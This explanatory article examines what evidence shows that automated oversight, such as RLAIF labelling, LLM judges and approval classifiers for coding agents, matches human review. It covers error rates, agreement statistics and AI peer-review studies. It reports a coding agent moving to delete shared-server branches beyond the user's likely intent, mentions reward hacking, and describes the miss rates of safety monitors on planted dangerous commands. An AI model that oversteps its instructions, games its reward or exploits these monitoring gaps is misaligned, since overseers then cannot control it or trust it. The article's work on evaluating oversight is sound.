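# What evidence should back a claim that automated oversight matches human oversight

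## What does it mean to say that automated oversight matches human oversight?

Automated oversight means using a model or program, instead of a human reviewer, to label an AI system's training data, grade its outputs, or approve or block the actions it attempts. People used to do all of this work. Developers now automate much of it, often claiming that the automated reviewer does the job as well as people did. That claim can mean several different things, and good evidence for one meaning may be poor evidence for another.

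Labelling happens while a model is in training. A reviewer reads two answers to the same request, such as two summaries of a long Reddit post whose author wonders whether to wish an ex a happy birthday, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these picks to score any answer, and the developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the picks and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does.

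Grading measures what a system can already do. A model judge is a language model that marks the system's outputs using a scoring guide in its prompt. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) concerns judges for a chatbot that coaches people in dental hygiene. Such a judge might have to mark whether the chatbot's advice on flossing is correct.

Approving happens while the system is working. Coding agents, which let a language model write code and run commands on someone's computer, can stop before a risky step and wait for a yes or no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the AI company's own coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

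The most obvious reason to automate oversight is money. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labelling one pair of summaries costs about $0.06 with a language model and $0.67 with a person, excluding the cost of training the annotators or setting up the model. For approvals, delay matters more than money. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an illustrative batch of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times; with an automated reviewer, the agent stopped to ask about three actions. Human reviewers also tire. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of approval prompts, and those tired of clicking can switch the prompts off, which leaves later actions unreviewed.

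### Four meanings of "matches"

A company that says its automated reviewer matches human review may mean that the two give the same verdicts on the same cases. It may mean that they are equally accurate, which requires a reference standard for the correct answer, such as an expert panel's ruling or an error the testers planted. It may mean that the downstream results are as good, so that a chatbot trained on machine labels serves its users as well as one trained on human labels. Or it may mean that the automated reviewer prevents as much harm as human reviewers do.

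If a machine gave the same verdict as a human on every case, the other three would follow, at least as long as people kept using the verdicts in the same way. No real reviewer does that, and human reviewers also disagree with each other. In practice, "the same verdicts" means a high agreement rate, so it matters a great deal which cases the machine and the human disagree on.

### Two ways to be wrong

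A reviewer who can only approve or block has two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong.

| | The action is bad | The action is good |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer blocks it** | Catch | False alarm |
| **Reviewer approves it** | Miss | Correct approval |

The miss rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer approves, calculated as misses divided by the total of the left-hand column. The false-alarm rate is the share of good actions that the reviewer blocks, calculated as false alarms divided by the total of the right-hand column. Medical researchers instead use sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) explains that it is usually better to report two figures than one because a missed disease and a needless treatment have different consequences.

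Developers can also reduce missed dangerous actions by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Anthropic's approval classifier works in two stages. The quick first stage, on its own, misses 6.6% of real dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags, which lowers false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

A single accuracy figure hides all this, especially when bad cases are rare. Suppose five reviewers judge a batch of 1,000 actions, 30 of which are bad.

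| Reviewer | Bad actions caught (of 30) | Good actions blocked (of 970) | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 97.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocks everything | 30 | 970 | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cautious | 24 | 34 | 96.0% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Ana | 15 | 0 | 98.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Ben | 15 | 0 | 98.5% | 50% | 0% |

Suppose 30 of 1,000 actions are bad. A reviewer who approves everything is right 97% of the time but catches none of the bad actions. A cautious reviewer who stops four in five of them can still have lower accuracy, if they also block enough good actions. Agreement rates have the same weakness. If an expert catches 27 of the bad actions and raises no false alarms, the reviewer who approves everything agrees with the expert on 973 of the 1,000 actions. This is why researchers often prefer chance-corrected agreement, which discounts the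 matches expected by chance.

An approval rate is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that they click by reflex, and it may be right, but careful reviewers would also approve 97% of prompts if 3% of them were bad. Trębacz and colleagues list their reviewer's 99.1% approval rate on real traffic under usability, and its catch rates on synthetic dangerous cases under safety.

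### Equally accurate, wrong in different places

Ana and Ben have identical figures in every column. Suppose that half the bad actions destroy files and half leak passwords, and that Ana catches only those that destroy files and Ben only those that leak passwords. A company that replaces Ana with Ben will see no change in accuracy, miss rate or false-alarm rate, but every action that destroys files will now go through. If it employed both and blocked every action that either objected to, it would catch all 30 bad actions.

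Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this property, which they call error consistency. They compare how often two decision makers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen if each erred independently. Two independent reviewers with 98.5% accuracy would be both right or both wrong on 97.05% of cases. For Ana and Ben the figure is 97.0%, so their error consistency is slightly below zero despite their high raw agreement. When Geirhos and colleagues gave the same images to people and to image-recognition networks, the networks made strikingly similar errors to one another, but the overlap between networks and people was little above chance. This result for 2020 vision systems does not automatically apply to language models that review text, but it does show that the overlap needs to be measured.

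In a recent test of its approval classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one planted dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers caught 143 of the planted commands, and the classifier caught 937. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and humans alone blocked six, so both caught 137 and both missed 110. Human and machine therefore gave the same verdict on only 23% of the commands. This result contradicts a claim that the classifier gives the same verdicts as humans, but it supports a claim that the classifier catches more of these planted commands, because nearly all the disagreements were over commands that only the classifier caught. Simply replacing the humans with the classifier would still mean missing the six commands that only humans caught.

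### From verdicts to results

Reward models offer the clearest evidence that a difference in accuracy need not lead to a difference in downstream results. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels, then tested both against human preferences that neither had seen. On summaries, the human-label model picked the preferred answer 79.3% of the time and the AI-label model 74.2%. When the researchers used each model to train a summariser, human evaluators preferred each summariser's work half the time, despite the five-point gap in reward model accuracy.

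*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also proves that training a chatbot can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly. Ranking depends only on which answer scores higher, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the chatbot is likely to produce, the scores give almost no signal about how to change the chatbot. The time needed to reach a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V<sup>−1/3</sup>, where V is the average variance of the scores, so it increases without limit as V approaches zero.

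Razin and colleagues tested this by taking a scoring model that stood in for true human preference and compressing its scores without changing their order. Because the order was unchanged, the resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but over a few rounds of training it improved a language model more slowly than reward models that ranked that model's own answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. Accuracy still matters, because with longer training an inaccurate reward model can lead to reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality stalls or falls.

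In grading, the downstream result is the decision someone bases on the grades. For example, two automated judges might grade 1,000 chatbot outputs, 50 of which people find toxic. The first judge misses 20 of the toxic outputs and wrongly flags 20 others. The second misses 40 and wrongly flags none. Both agree with people on 96% of outputs, but the first puts the rate of toxic output at the correct 5%, while the second puts it at 1%. Even so, the first judge would let 20 toxic outputs through if it were used as a filter.

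Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, found a gap of this sort with five commercial models and a public set of reader comments. The judge that ranked highest on the usual agreement measures made the same allow-or-suppress decision as human raters on 55% of comments, while the best available judge did so on 84%. This result assumes that, for ambiguous comments, 30% of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. If the share was 20% or less, the judge that the usual measures favoured was also the best one. The data don't show what the share was, because raters could give only one answer each.

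### From results to harm

Error rates give every miss the same weight, however much harm it causes. If the company can restore deleted files from a backup in a few minutes but cannot recall a leaked password, Ben prevents more harm than Ana even though their error rates are the same. The reviewer who blocks everything prevents all the harm, but is only 3% accurate and also stops all useful work. Good average results downstream are not enough to show a match either, because two chatbots can please users equally often even if one of them, once in 100,000 conversations, gives advice that puts someone in hospital.

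A reviewer must also be switched on. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its agent start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. An approval procedure prevents nothing in those sessions, however careful it is, so a less accurate reviewer that people are willing to leave on could do more good.

Medical researchers have drawn this distinction for longer. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* argues that even a highly accurate diagnostic test should stay out of routine use if it doesn't improve patients' health. It therefore recommends trials that compare whole procedures, from test to treatment to outcome. A Swedish trial of breast screening came close to that standard. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support, then counted interval cancers, which surface after a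 screening has missed them. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Measuring how often the software agreed with radiologists could not have shown this. Radiologists still read the scans in both groups, so the trial supports the combination of radiologists and AI, not the software alone.

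### The parts of a testable claim

Others can check a claim that automated oversight matches human oversight only if it specifies the task, because a judge that is good enough to estimate how common toxic output is may be useless as a filter. The claim must also specify which people serve as the baseline and what conditions they work under. Anthropic wrote that its classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and later that it "matched or outperformed manual review" as typical users practise it. Both statements can be true because they compare the classifier with different people.

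The comparison also depends on the population of cases. Korevaar and colleagues stress that a test's accuracy varies with where and how people use it. Even if the error rates stayed the same, their practical meaning would change with how common bad actions are. The cautious reviewer in the table raises 34 false alarms for 24 catches. If only three actions in 10,000 were bad, the same error rates would produce about 350 false alarms for two or three catches.

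The last two parts are the measure and the margin. For a reviewer who approves and blocks, the measure is both the rate of wrong approvals and the rate of wrong blocks. The margin is the largest shortfall that still counts as a match. Developers should set the measure and the margin before they see any results. Korevaar and colleagues cite a survey of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies in which only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims, and they warn that this leaves ample room for "spin".

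A claim with all five parts might read, "On commands that our coding agents propose in ordinary work, the classifier's miss rate is at most two percentage points above that of our own engineers reviewing the same commands at their normal pace, and its false-alarm rate is at most one point above theirs." A batch of 1,000 commands with 30 bad ones would be too small to test this claim, because a single extra miss would change the miss rate by 3.3 points.

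## Which human reviewers are the right comparison, and who settles disagreements?

The number of mistakes human reviewers make on the same cases will depend on whether they are crowd workers on a labelling site, raters with weeks of training, specialists in the subject, users clicking through prompts at the end of the day, or panels that vote. An automated reviewer can therefore be mediocre and still match some of these groups, or very good and still fall short of others.

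In 2026, much of the argument about this concerned scientific peer review, in which researchers criticise a paper before a journal publishes it. A Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), describes a test in which Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues gave 15 language models clinical-trial papers containing known methodological errors. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, and people found about 27%.

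Even the weakest model therefore did about twice as well as one person. But journals usually use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently find 27% of the errors, together they find 1 − 0.73³, or 61%. That is more than the weakest model found, but far less than the best model found. Real reviewers probably miss many of the same difficult errors, so a real panel would find less than 61%.

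Matching a weak baseline can be almost meaningless. In *Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Olsson (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with two second-year medical students on 12 published trials. Two ear, nose and throat specialists marked the anonymised appraisals, and no difference between any two conditions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Olsson recommends only cautious further study, and two students are too few to support much more than that. The result can't show that GPT-4o appraises trials as well as a doctor does.

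The right human baseline depends on the claim, and it isn't always the best available people. Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, wants to compare AI with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid, because that is the available alternative (cited in Turner 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). An editor who is thinking of replacing a journal's present reviewers needs this comparison. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, instead compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with well-paid outside experts, which is closer to the evidence needed to show that AI reviews papers better than people can.

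### Time, pay, tools, information and stakes

The same people will also do better or worse depending on how they work, and tools alone can change a result. According to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on King and Worthington's study, Claude beat the experts at pointing authors to relevant sources in 62% of pairs when it had no web access and in every pair when it could search the web.

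Human and AI reviewers may each have information the other lacks. King and Worthington's human reviewers could open supplementary files that Claude did not receive, while Claude might have been trained on the published versions of older papers. To test whether that training helped, the researchers compared its reviews of old and new drafts. 新智元 reports that Claude's reviews without web access averaged 8.2 out of 10 on papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026, so memory probably helped little.

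Pay and stakes affect how hard people try. King and Worthington's experts knew that good work could bring another paid assignment, whereas a volunteer in an experiment may know that nothing depends on the answer. Time matters most when the real job is hurried, because an engineer who has ten minutes to study a command in a test may give it ten seconds at work.

Whether human reviewers and the automated system should work under equal conditions depends on the claim. If the claim is that the system is as capable as people, both should have the same time, tools and information. To support a claim that it can replace them, a study should compare it with people working as they normally do, even if the system has advantages, since it will have the same advantages after the switch. Either way, readers need to know what the conditions were.

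*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, lists what developers should disclose about a human baseline:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
- how the people scored, with a reason for any summary figure that is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model
- how the human test differed from the model's test
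- the conditions under which people took the test, including the resources they could use

A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment. This list isn't specific to chemistry or biology, and would work equally well for a model judge or an approval classifier. Developers don't yet follow it closely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. The developers reported many of the details inconsistently, and all three omitted a few.

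### Who is right when the machine and the people disagree?

A reference standard built from human verdicts becomes unreliable once the machine may be better than the humans. Suppose human reviewers each judge yes-or-no cases correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If three of them vote and testers treat the majority verdict as correct, the answer key is wrong on 10.4% of cases.

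| Reviewer | Really correct | Score against the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect machine | 100% | 89.6% |
| Very good machine | 95% | 85.6% |
| Machine that always copies the majority | 89.6% | 100% |
| Human who sat on the panel | 80% | 84.0% |
| Human who did not | 80% | 73.8% |

The very good machine makes a quarter as many mistakes as the human panellist but scores less than two points higher. The gap is small partly because panellists help to write the answers that testers mark them against. Testers can fix that by scoring each person against a panel of other people. The rest of the problem is harder to fix, because under this reference standard copying the majority scores better than being right. Adding more reviewers helps if their mistakes are independent, but if most reviewers share a false belief, a larger panel will still vote for it. Majority vote is much safer when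 the question is what people prefer, such as which of two summaries they would rather read.

An expert adjudicator can overrule the majority. The ruling is most useful when the expert checks something, for instance by running the code or finding the relevant passage, and doesn't know which verdict came from the machine. Otherwise it is one more opinion, possibly from someone less accurate than the machine. Sending the expert only the cases on which human and machine disagree saves time but hides everything both of them missed. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, an expert who reviewed only disagreements would never have seen the 110 dangerous commands that both the tester and the classifier let through.

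Anthropic knew about those 110 because it had planted them. Planting errors lets testers know the right answer in advance, even if no available expert could have found it. But testers can plant only the errors they think of, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A reviewer who raises 30 objections to every paper will also catch many planted errors, so the test needs cases without errors to measure false alarms.

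Later outcomes, such as the interval cancers in the Swedish screening trial, don't depend on reviewers' opinions. But they take time to appear, and often only one of the two verdicts leads to an outcome anyone can observe. If a reviewer blocks a command, nobody finds out whether it would have destroyed a database.

Past human decisions are human verdicts, even when they look like outcomes. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes asking six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted under 25% of its submissions, and Verma concludes that there are serious doubts about trusting AI with peer review. A model that accepts everything is useless for selecting papers, but the case against o3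 and GPT-5 is weaker. Conferences have limited room, and Verma gave the models no target acceptance rate. The 25% figure is also for the whole conference, and the acceptance rate for the 137 manuscripts may have been different. Asking the models to rank the papers would have been a fairer test.

In fields where experts often disagree, researchers sometimes use the level of agreement between experts as the benchmark. Liang, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of points in one review that also appeared in another review of the same paper. For Nature journals, the overlap was 30.85% between GPT-4 and a human and 28.58% between two humans. *Just Ask the Model* takes the same approach to 60 economics and social-science papers and finds that GPT-5 Pro's quality rankings agree with human evaluators' rankings at least as well as the evaluators' rankings agree with each other.

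If a machine agrees with humans more often than they agree with each other, that can be evidence of accuracy. Under the assumptions in the table, two humans would agree on 68% of cases, and a machine would agree with a human more often than that only if it were right more than 80% of the time. The inference fails if the machine has learned people's shared mistakes. For example, a machine that favors famous universities as much as human reviewers do will agree with them more often without being any more accurate.

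### Claude against paid experts

King and Worthington took their human reviews from rapidPeer, a service that gives academics comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which King directs, runs the service. Specialists in each field choose reviewers from other universities, who are asked to read the whole draft and write at least 1.5 to 2 pages of advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality high or very high. The study covers every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers. Ten of them had two reviewers, so there were 134 human reviews.

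Claude reviewed each paper twice. In the matched condition, it followed the same guidelines as the experts and had no tools. In the tuned condition, it followed a prompt written for it and could search the web, averaging 12.4 searches per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews. Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. This guards against any tendency to favour whichever text comes first. Claude won 132 pairs and the experts won none, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two pairs, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order changed.

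Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each, without knowing who or what had written the reviews, and chose Claude's in 26 of 30 judgments. 新智元 emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time but with each other only 80% of the time. The 87% adds no information, because GPT-5.5 picked Claude's review whenever it chose between the two, so its agreement with the editors is the same 26 out of 30. The chance-corrected agreement is zero, as it is for any judge whose verdict never varies. Editors can agree or disagree only about pairs they have both seen, so the 80% figure implies that the 30 judgments cover far fewer than 30 papers, and probably only ten pairs.

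King and Worthington also checked whether the reviews were accurate. A model split the experts' reviews and Claude's matched reviews into separate claims and looked for evidence in the manuscript that contradicted each one. For example, a reviewer might complain that a paper has no robustness tests when section 5 describes them. EconoTimes reports that 152 of the experts' 956 assessments were wrong (15.9%), compared with 57 of Claude's 1,039 (5.5%).

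The researchers also tested the checker. 新智元 reports that people rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87, and that in the other three the checker had wrongly faulted Claude. They also planted 258 statements they had altered to be false, and the checker caught all of them without rejecting any of 258 true ones. The audit is the strongest part of the study because it checks both reviewers against the manuscript instead of asking which review someone prefers, and because it measures the checker's own accuracy. One weakness is that claims the checker could not verify stayed in the totals without counting as errors, so a reviewer could lower their error rate by being vague.

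### Heng Li's objections

In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the computational biologist Heng Li objects to the use of an AI judge because AIs "think alike". King and Worthington had partly anticipated this objection. They chose a judge from a different company and had Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments. 新智元 reports that the rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. Claude also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length.

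These checks make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 was just rewarding fluent or lengthy prose, but they don't rule out a bias towards reviews that raise the points it would have raised itself. Such a bias may favour AI reviewers, since *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found much more overlap between them (21.0%) than between human reviewers (3.1%). The audit of claims doesn't rule out this bias either, because a criticism can describe the paper accurately and still be trivial.

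Li also argues that the editors could not judge scientific depth without reading the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. This seems right, because an editor who sees only the reviews can tell which is clearer and more detailed, but not which one missed the paper's main flaw. In a later check, King and Worthington gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscripts, and Dolan reports that it still preferred Claude's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. This answers Li's objection for the AI judge but not for the editors. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) reports a related criticism, that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects.

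*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* comes much closer to what Li wants. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, although their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The finding about incorrect criticisms seems to contradict King and Worthington's error rates, but King and Worthington counted only statements that the manuscript contradicts, while the scientists could also reject a criticism that described the paper accurately and drew a bad conclusion from it. The two studies also covered different models and fields.

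### When authors judge the reviews

Authors know their own papers better than any editor, though they may favour whichever reviewer asks for less work. Li concludes that authors and reviewers, when asked, generally don't rate AI review as better than human review. In one of the studies behind this conclusion, by Lemberger and colleagues (2026), authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. They overwhelmingly preferred using AI to check a manuscript before submission to using it to replace reviewers.

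The largest study in Li's survey had mostly opposite results. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a major AI conference, added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Authors and committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires, rating their agreement with statements about a review from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. On the other three, respondents thought AI reviews were more likely than human reviews to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

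The survey is larger than King and Worthington's editor test, but it was not blind, because the conference labelled the AI reviews. Responding was also voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so at most 2.5% of those reviews have an author's rating. Respondents didn't regard AI and human reviews as interchangeable. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

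Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. Their system, which reviews a paper in several stages, found 64% of them, while the same kind of model with a single prompt found 43%. This shows that the stages help, but not that the system matches human reviewers, because no humans took the test. Rust's team had a human figure for its planted errors, but it appears to come from an earlier study of 607 reviewers, who worked at a different time and under different conditions. A better design would give the same altered papers to current reviewers and to the model, mix in unaltered papers, and count false criticisms as well as errors found.

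None of these studies measured whether the reviews led to better papers. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure how much revision improved the drafts, and Li found no study of AI reviews in ordinary journal reviewing, where authors must answer every point. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning drafts to human or AI review, letting the authors revise, and asking specialists to compare the revised papers without telling them which kind of review each paper had received.

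## What does agreement with held-out human ratings show?

Developers usually test an automated reviewer by counting how often its verdicts match people's on the same cases. High agreement is direct evidence that the machine judges as those people do, but its value as evidence of accuracy depends on how often the people are right and whether the machine shares their mistakes.

### Agreement beyond luck

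The agreement rate is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. If a person and a model each label 1,000 chatbot answers as harmful or fine, the agreement rate is the share of answers they label the same way.

| | Model: harmful | Model: fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: harmful** | 10 | 25 |
| **Person: fine** | 25 | 940 |

They agree on 950 answers, or 95%. But each of them calls only 3.5% of the answers harmful. If they had handed out their labels at random at those rates, both would have said "harmful" on 0.1% of answers (0.035 × 0.035) and "fine" on 93.1% (0.965 × 0.965), so luck alone would have produced 93.2% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two reviewers cover:

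kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.950 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) = 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. The low kappa here reflects the fact that the model flagged only 10 of the 35 answers the person thought harmful, which the 95% agreement rate doesn't show. If both reviewers had called half the answers harmful, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

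Kappa changes with the mix of cases even when the reviewers don't. If a model misses 10% of what a person flags and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, its kappa is 0.85 when the person flags half the cases and 0.40 when the person flags one in 50. The labels that researchers often attach to ranges of kappa, such as "fair" and "substantial", don't account for this. A developer who reports kappa should therefore also publish the table of counts used to calculate it.

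Kappa compares two reviewers who have both judged every case. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of reviewers, allows missing ratings, and can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer together than a 1 and a 5. It equals one minus the ratio of the average disagreement between ratings of the same case to the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from all the cases. For the table above, alpha is also 0.26.

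### People as the yardstick

No single threshold for kappa or alpha suits every task, because people agree much more on some questions than on others. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 datasets, in which alpha among the human raters ranged from 0.01 for preferences between synthetic voices to 0.90 for a set of texts about loneliness. An individual rater would also not agree perfectly with the majority. Researchers therefore usually compare machine-human agreement with human-human agreement.

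*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) compares a GPT-4o judge with human experts at grading rewritten eligibility rules for clinical trials from 0 to 4. Ten experts rated 160 held-out cases. On a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, agreement was 0.69 between the judge and the experts, and between 0.53 and 0.82 among the experts. Ro and Abbasi-Asl conclude that the judge is not measurably worse than a representative human rater on that scale. But falling inside the human range is a low bar, because the two experts who agree least set the bottom of it. When the verdict was only acceptable or unacceptable, the kappa between the judge and the experts was just 0.29. That is the relevant figure for anyone who wants the judge to accept or reject rewrites, even though the judge fell within the human range on the five-point scale.

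A machine can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other, even though people often call human agreement a ceiling. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), for example, the average kappa between human annotators was 0.29, and the average between a language model and each human was 0.44. This can happen when the machine makes fewer careless mistakes than the raters do, because mistakes by both people lower the agreement between two raters, while mostly the person's mistakes lower the agreement between a rater and the machine.

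The human baseline can also vary. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), calibrating human coders may raise their agreement with each other, but it also gives them information the models lack. Careless raters lower the baseline, which makes a machine look better than it is.

### What "held out" rules out

Held-out ratings are human judgments that played no part in building, prompting or tuning the automated judge. Training a model on the ratings and then testing it on them plainly violates this condition, but other violations are easier to commit by accident. For example, a developer might read the cases where the judge and humans disagree, rewrite the judge's instructions, and measure agreement again on the same cases. The new instructions are then partly fitted to those people's answers, and the agreement rate will probably fall on fresh cases. Developers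 can put rated examples in the judge's prompt, or use them to choose the cutoff score for a pass, as long as the test leaves those examples out.

Picking the best of many judges by their test results also breaks the rule. If 20 useless prompts each had an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) covers the automated grading of students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 grading criteria (87%), at least one combination of model and prompt passed a test for replacing human graders. The researchers intended the 87% as an upper bound, since it assumes that someone picks the combination after seeing the human grades. Only 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed, which is the success rate to expect from picking one at random. A claim that a grader can replace people needs a third figure, the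 pass rate when combinations are chosen on one set of human grades and tested on another.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test in that study comes from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It turns the human yardstick into a yes-or-no procedure by asking whether a model resembles a group of human annotators about as well as a member of the group does. At least three people and the model label the same random sample of cases. The researchers then take these steps:

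1. Leave out one annotator, say Dana. For each case, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as Dana. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.
2. Find the proportion of cases on which the model does at least as well as Dana, and the proportion on which Dana does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
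3. Subtract an allowance, epsilon, from Dana's proportion, because the model is cheaper. Use a t-test to check whether the model's proportion is significantly higher than what is left.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, then apply a stricter threshold for significance, because several tests give luck several chances. The correction, known as Benjamini–Yekutieli, keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%.
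5. Compute the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the model beat. The model passes if it beat at least half.

Suppose that on 100 cases the model is closer to the other raters 12 times, Dana is closer 10 times, and they tie 78 times. Counting ties for both, the model's proportion is 90% and Dana's is 88%. Without an allowance, the two-point lead could easily be luck (p = 0.34). With an epsilon of 0.1, the model only has to beat 78%, which is Dana's 88% minus 10 points, and it wins (p = 0.006). A win therefore means the model is probably not worse than Dana by more than the allowance. It doesn't mean the model is better than Dana or equally good.

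Users of the test sometimes forget this. *From Directions to Regions* reports that a model won all three comparisons on 58 cases with an epsilon of 0.1. It describes the model both as having "significantly outperformed" the humans and as "statistically indistinguishable" from them. The kappas suggest that the model may have outperformed the humans, but the test establishes neither claim. A rival procedure in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) does test for equivalence, by checking whether agreement within a panel stays about the same when the model replaces one person.

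Calderon and colleagues tried their test on ten datasets with six models that newer ones have since surpassed: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral v3. They set epsilon at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Two of the datasets include images, which Llama and Mistral could not process.

| Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
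|---|---|---|
| Name the relationship between two words | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Judge the sentiment of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Give restaurant reviews a star rating | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Answer questions about the framing of climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Rate the quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Assess emotional support offered to queer youth | Experts | 2 of 6 |
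| Choose the better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Rate summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Score features of skin lesions | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Describe abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

The models passed in 25 of 56 pairings. With four rated examples in the prompt, two models also passed on summaries, but none ever passed on chatbot conversations, the task closest to labelling data for RLHF. The summary and conversation datasets are well known and public, so the models may have seen the ratings in training. Since no model passed on either dataset without examples, leaked ratings can hardly explain the passes elsewhere.

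The results depend heavily on epsilon. Above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly every model failed. Calderon and colleagues recommend the largest epsilon for experts because experts cost the most. That is reasonable for a researcher on a tight budget, but it makes the test most lenient on the tasks that need the most expertise.

Lopsided labels are a problem here too. The experts who rated summaries for factual consistency gave 89% of them the top mark of 5. A judge that answered 5 every time would tie with the humans on nearly every summary, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that it would pass the test. They suggest giving more weight to cases with rare labels.

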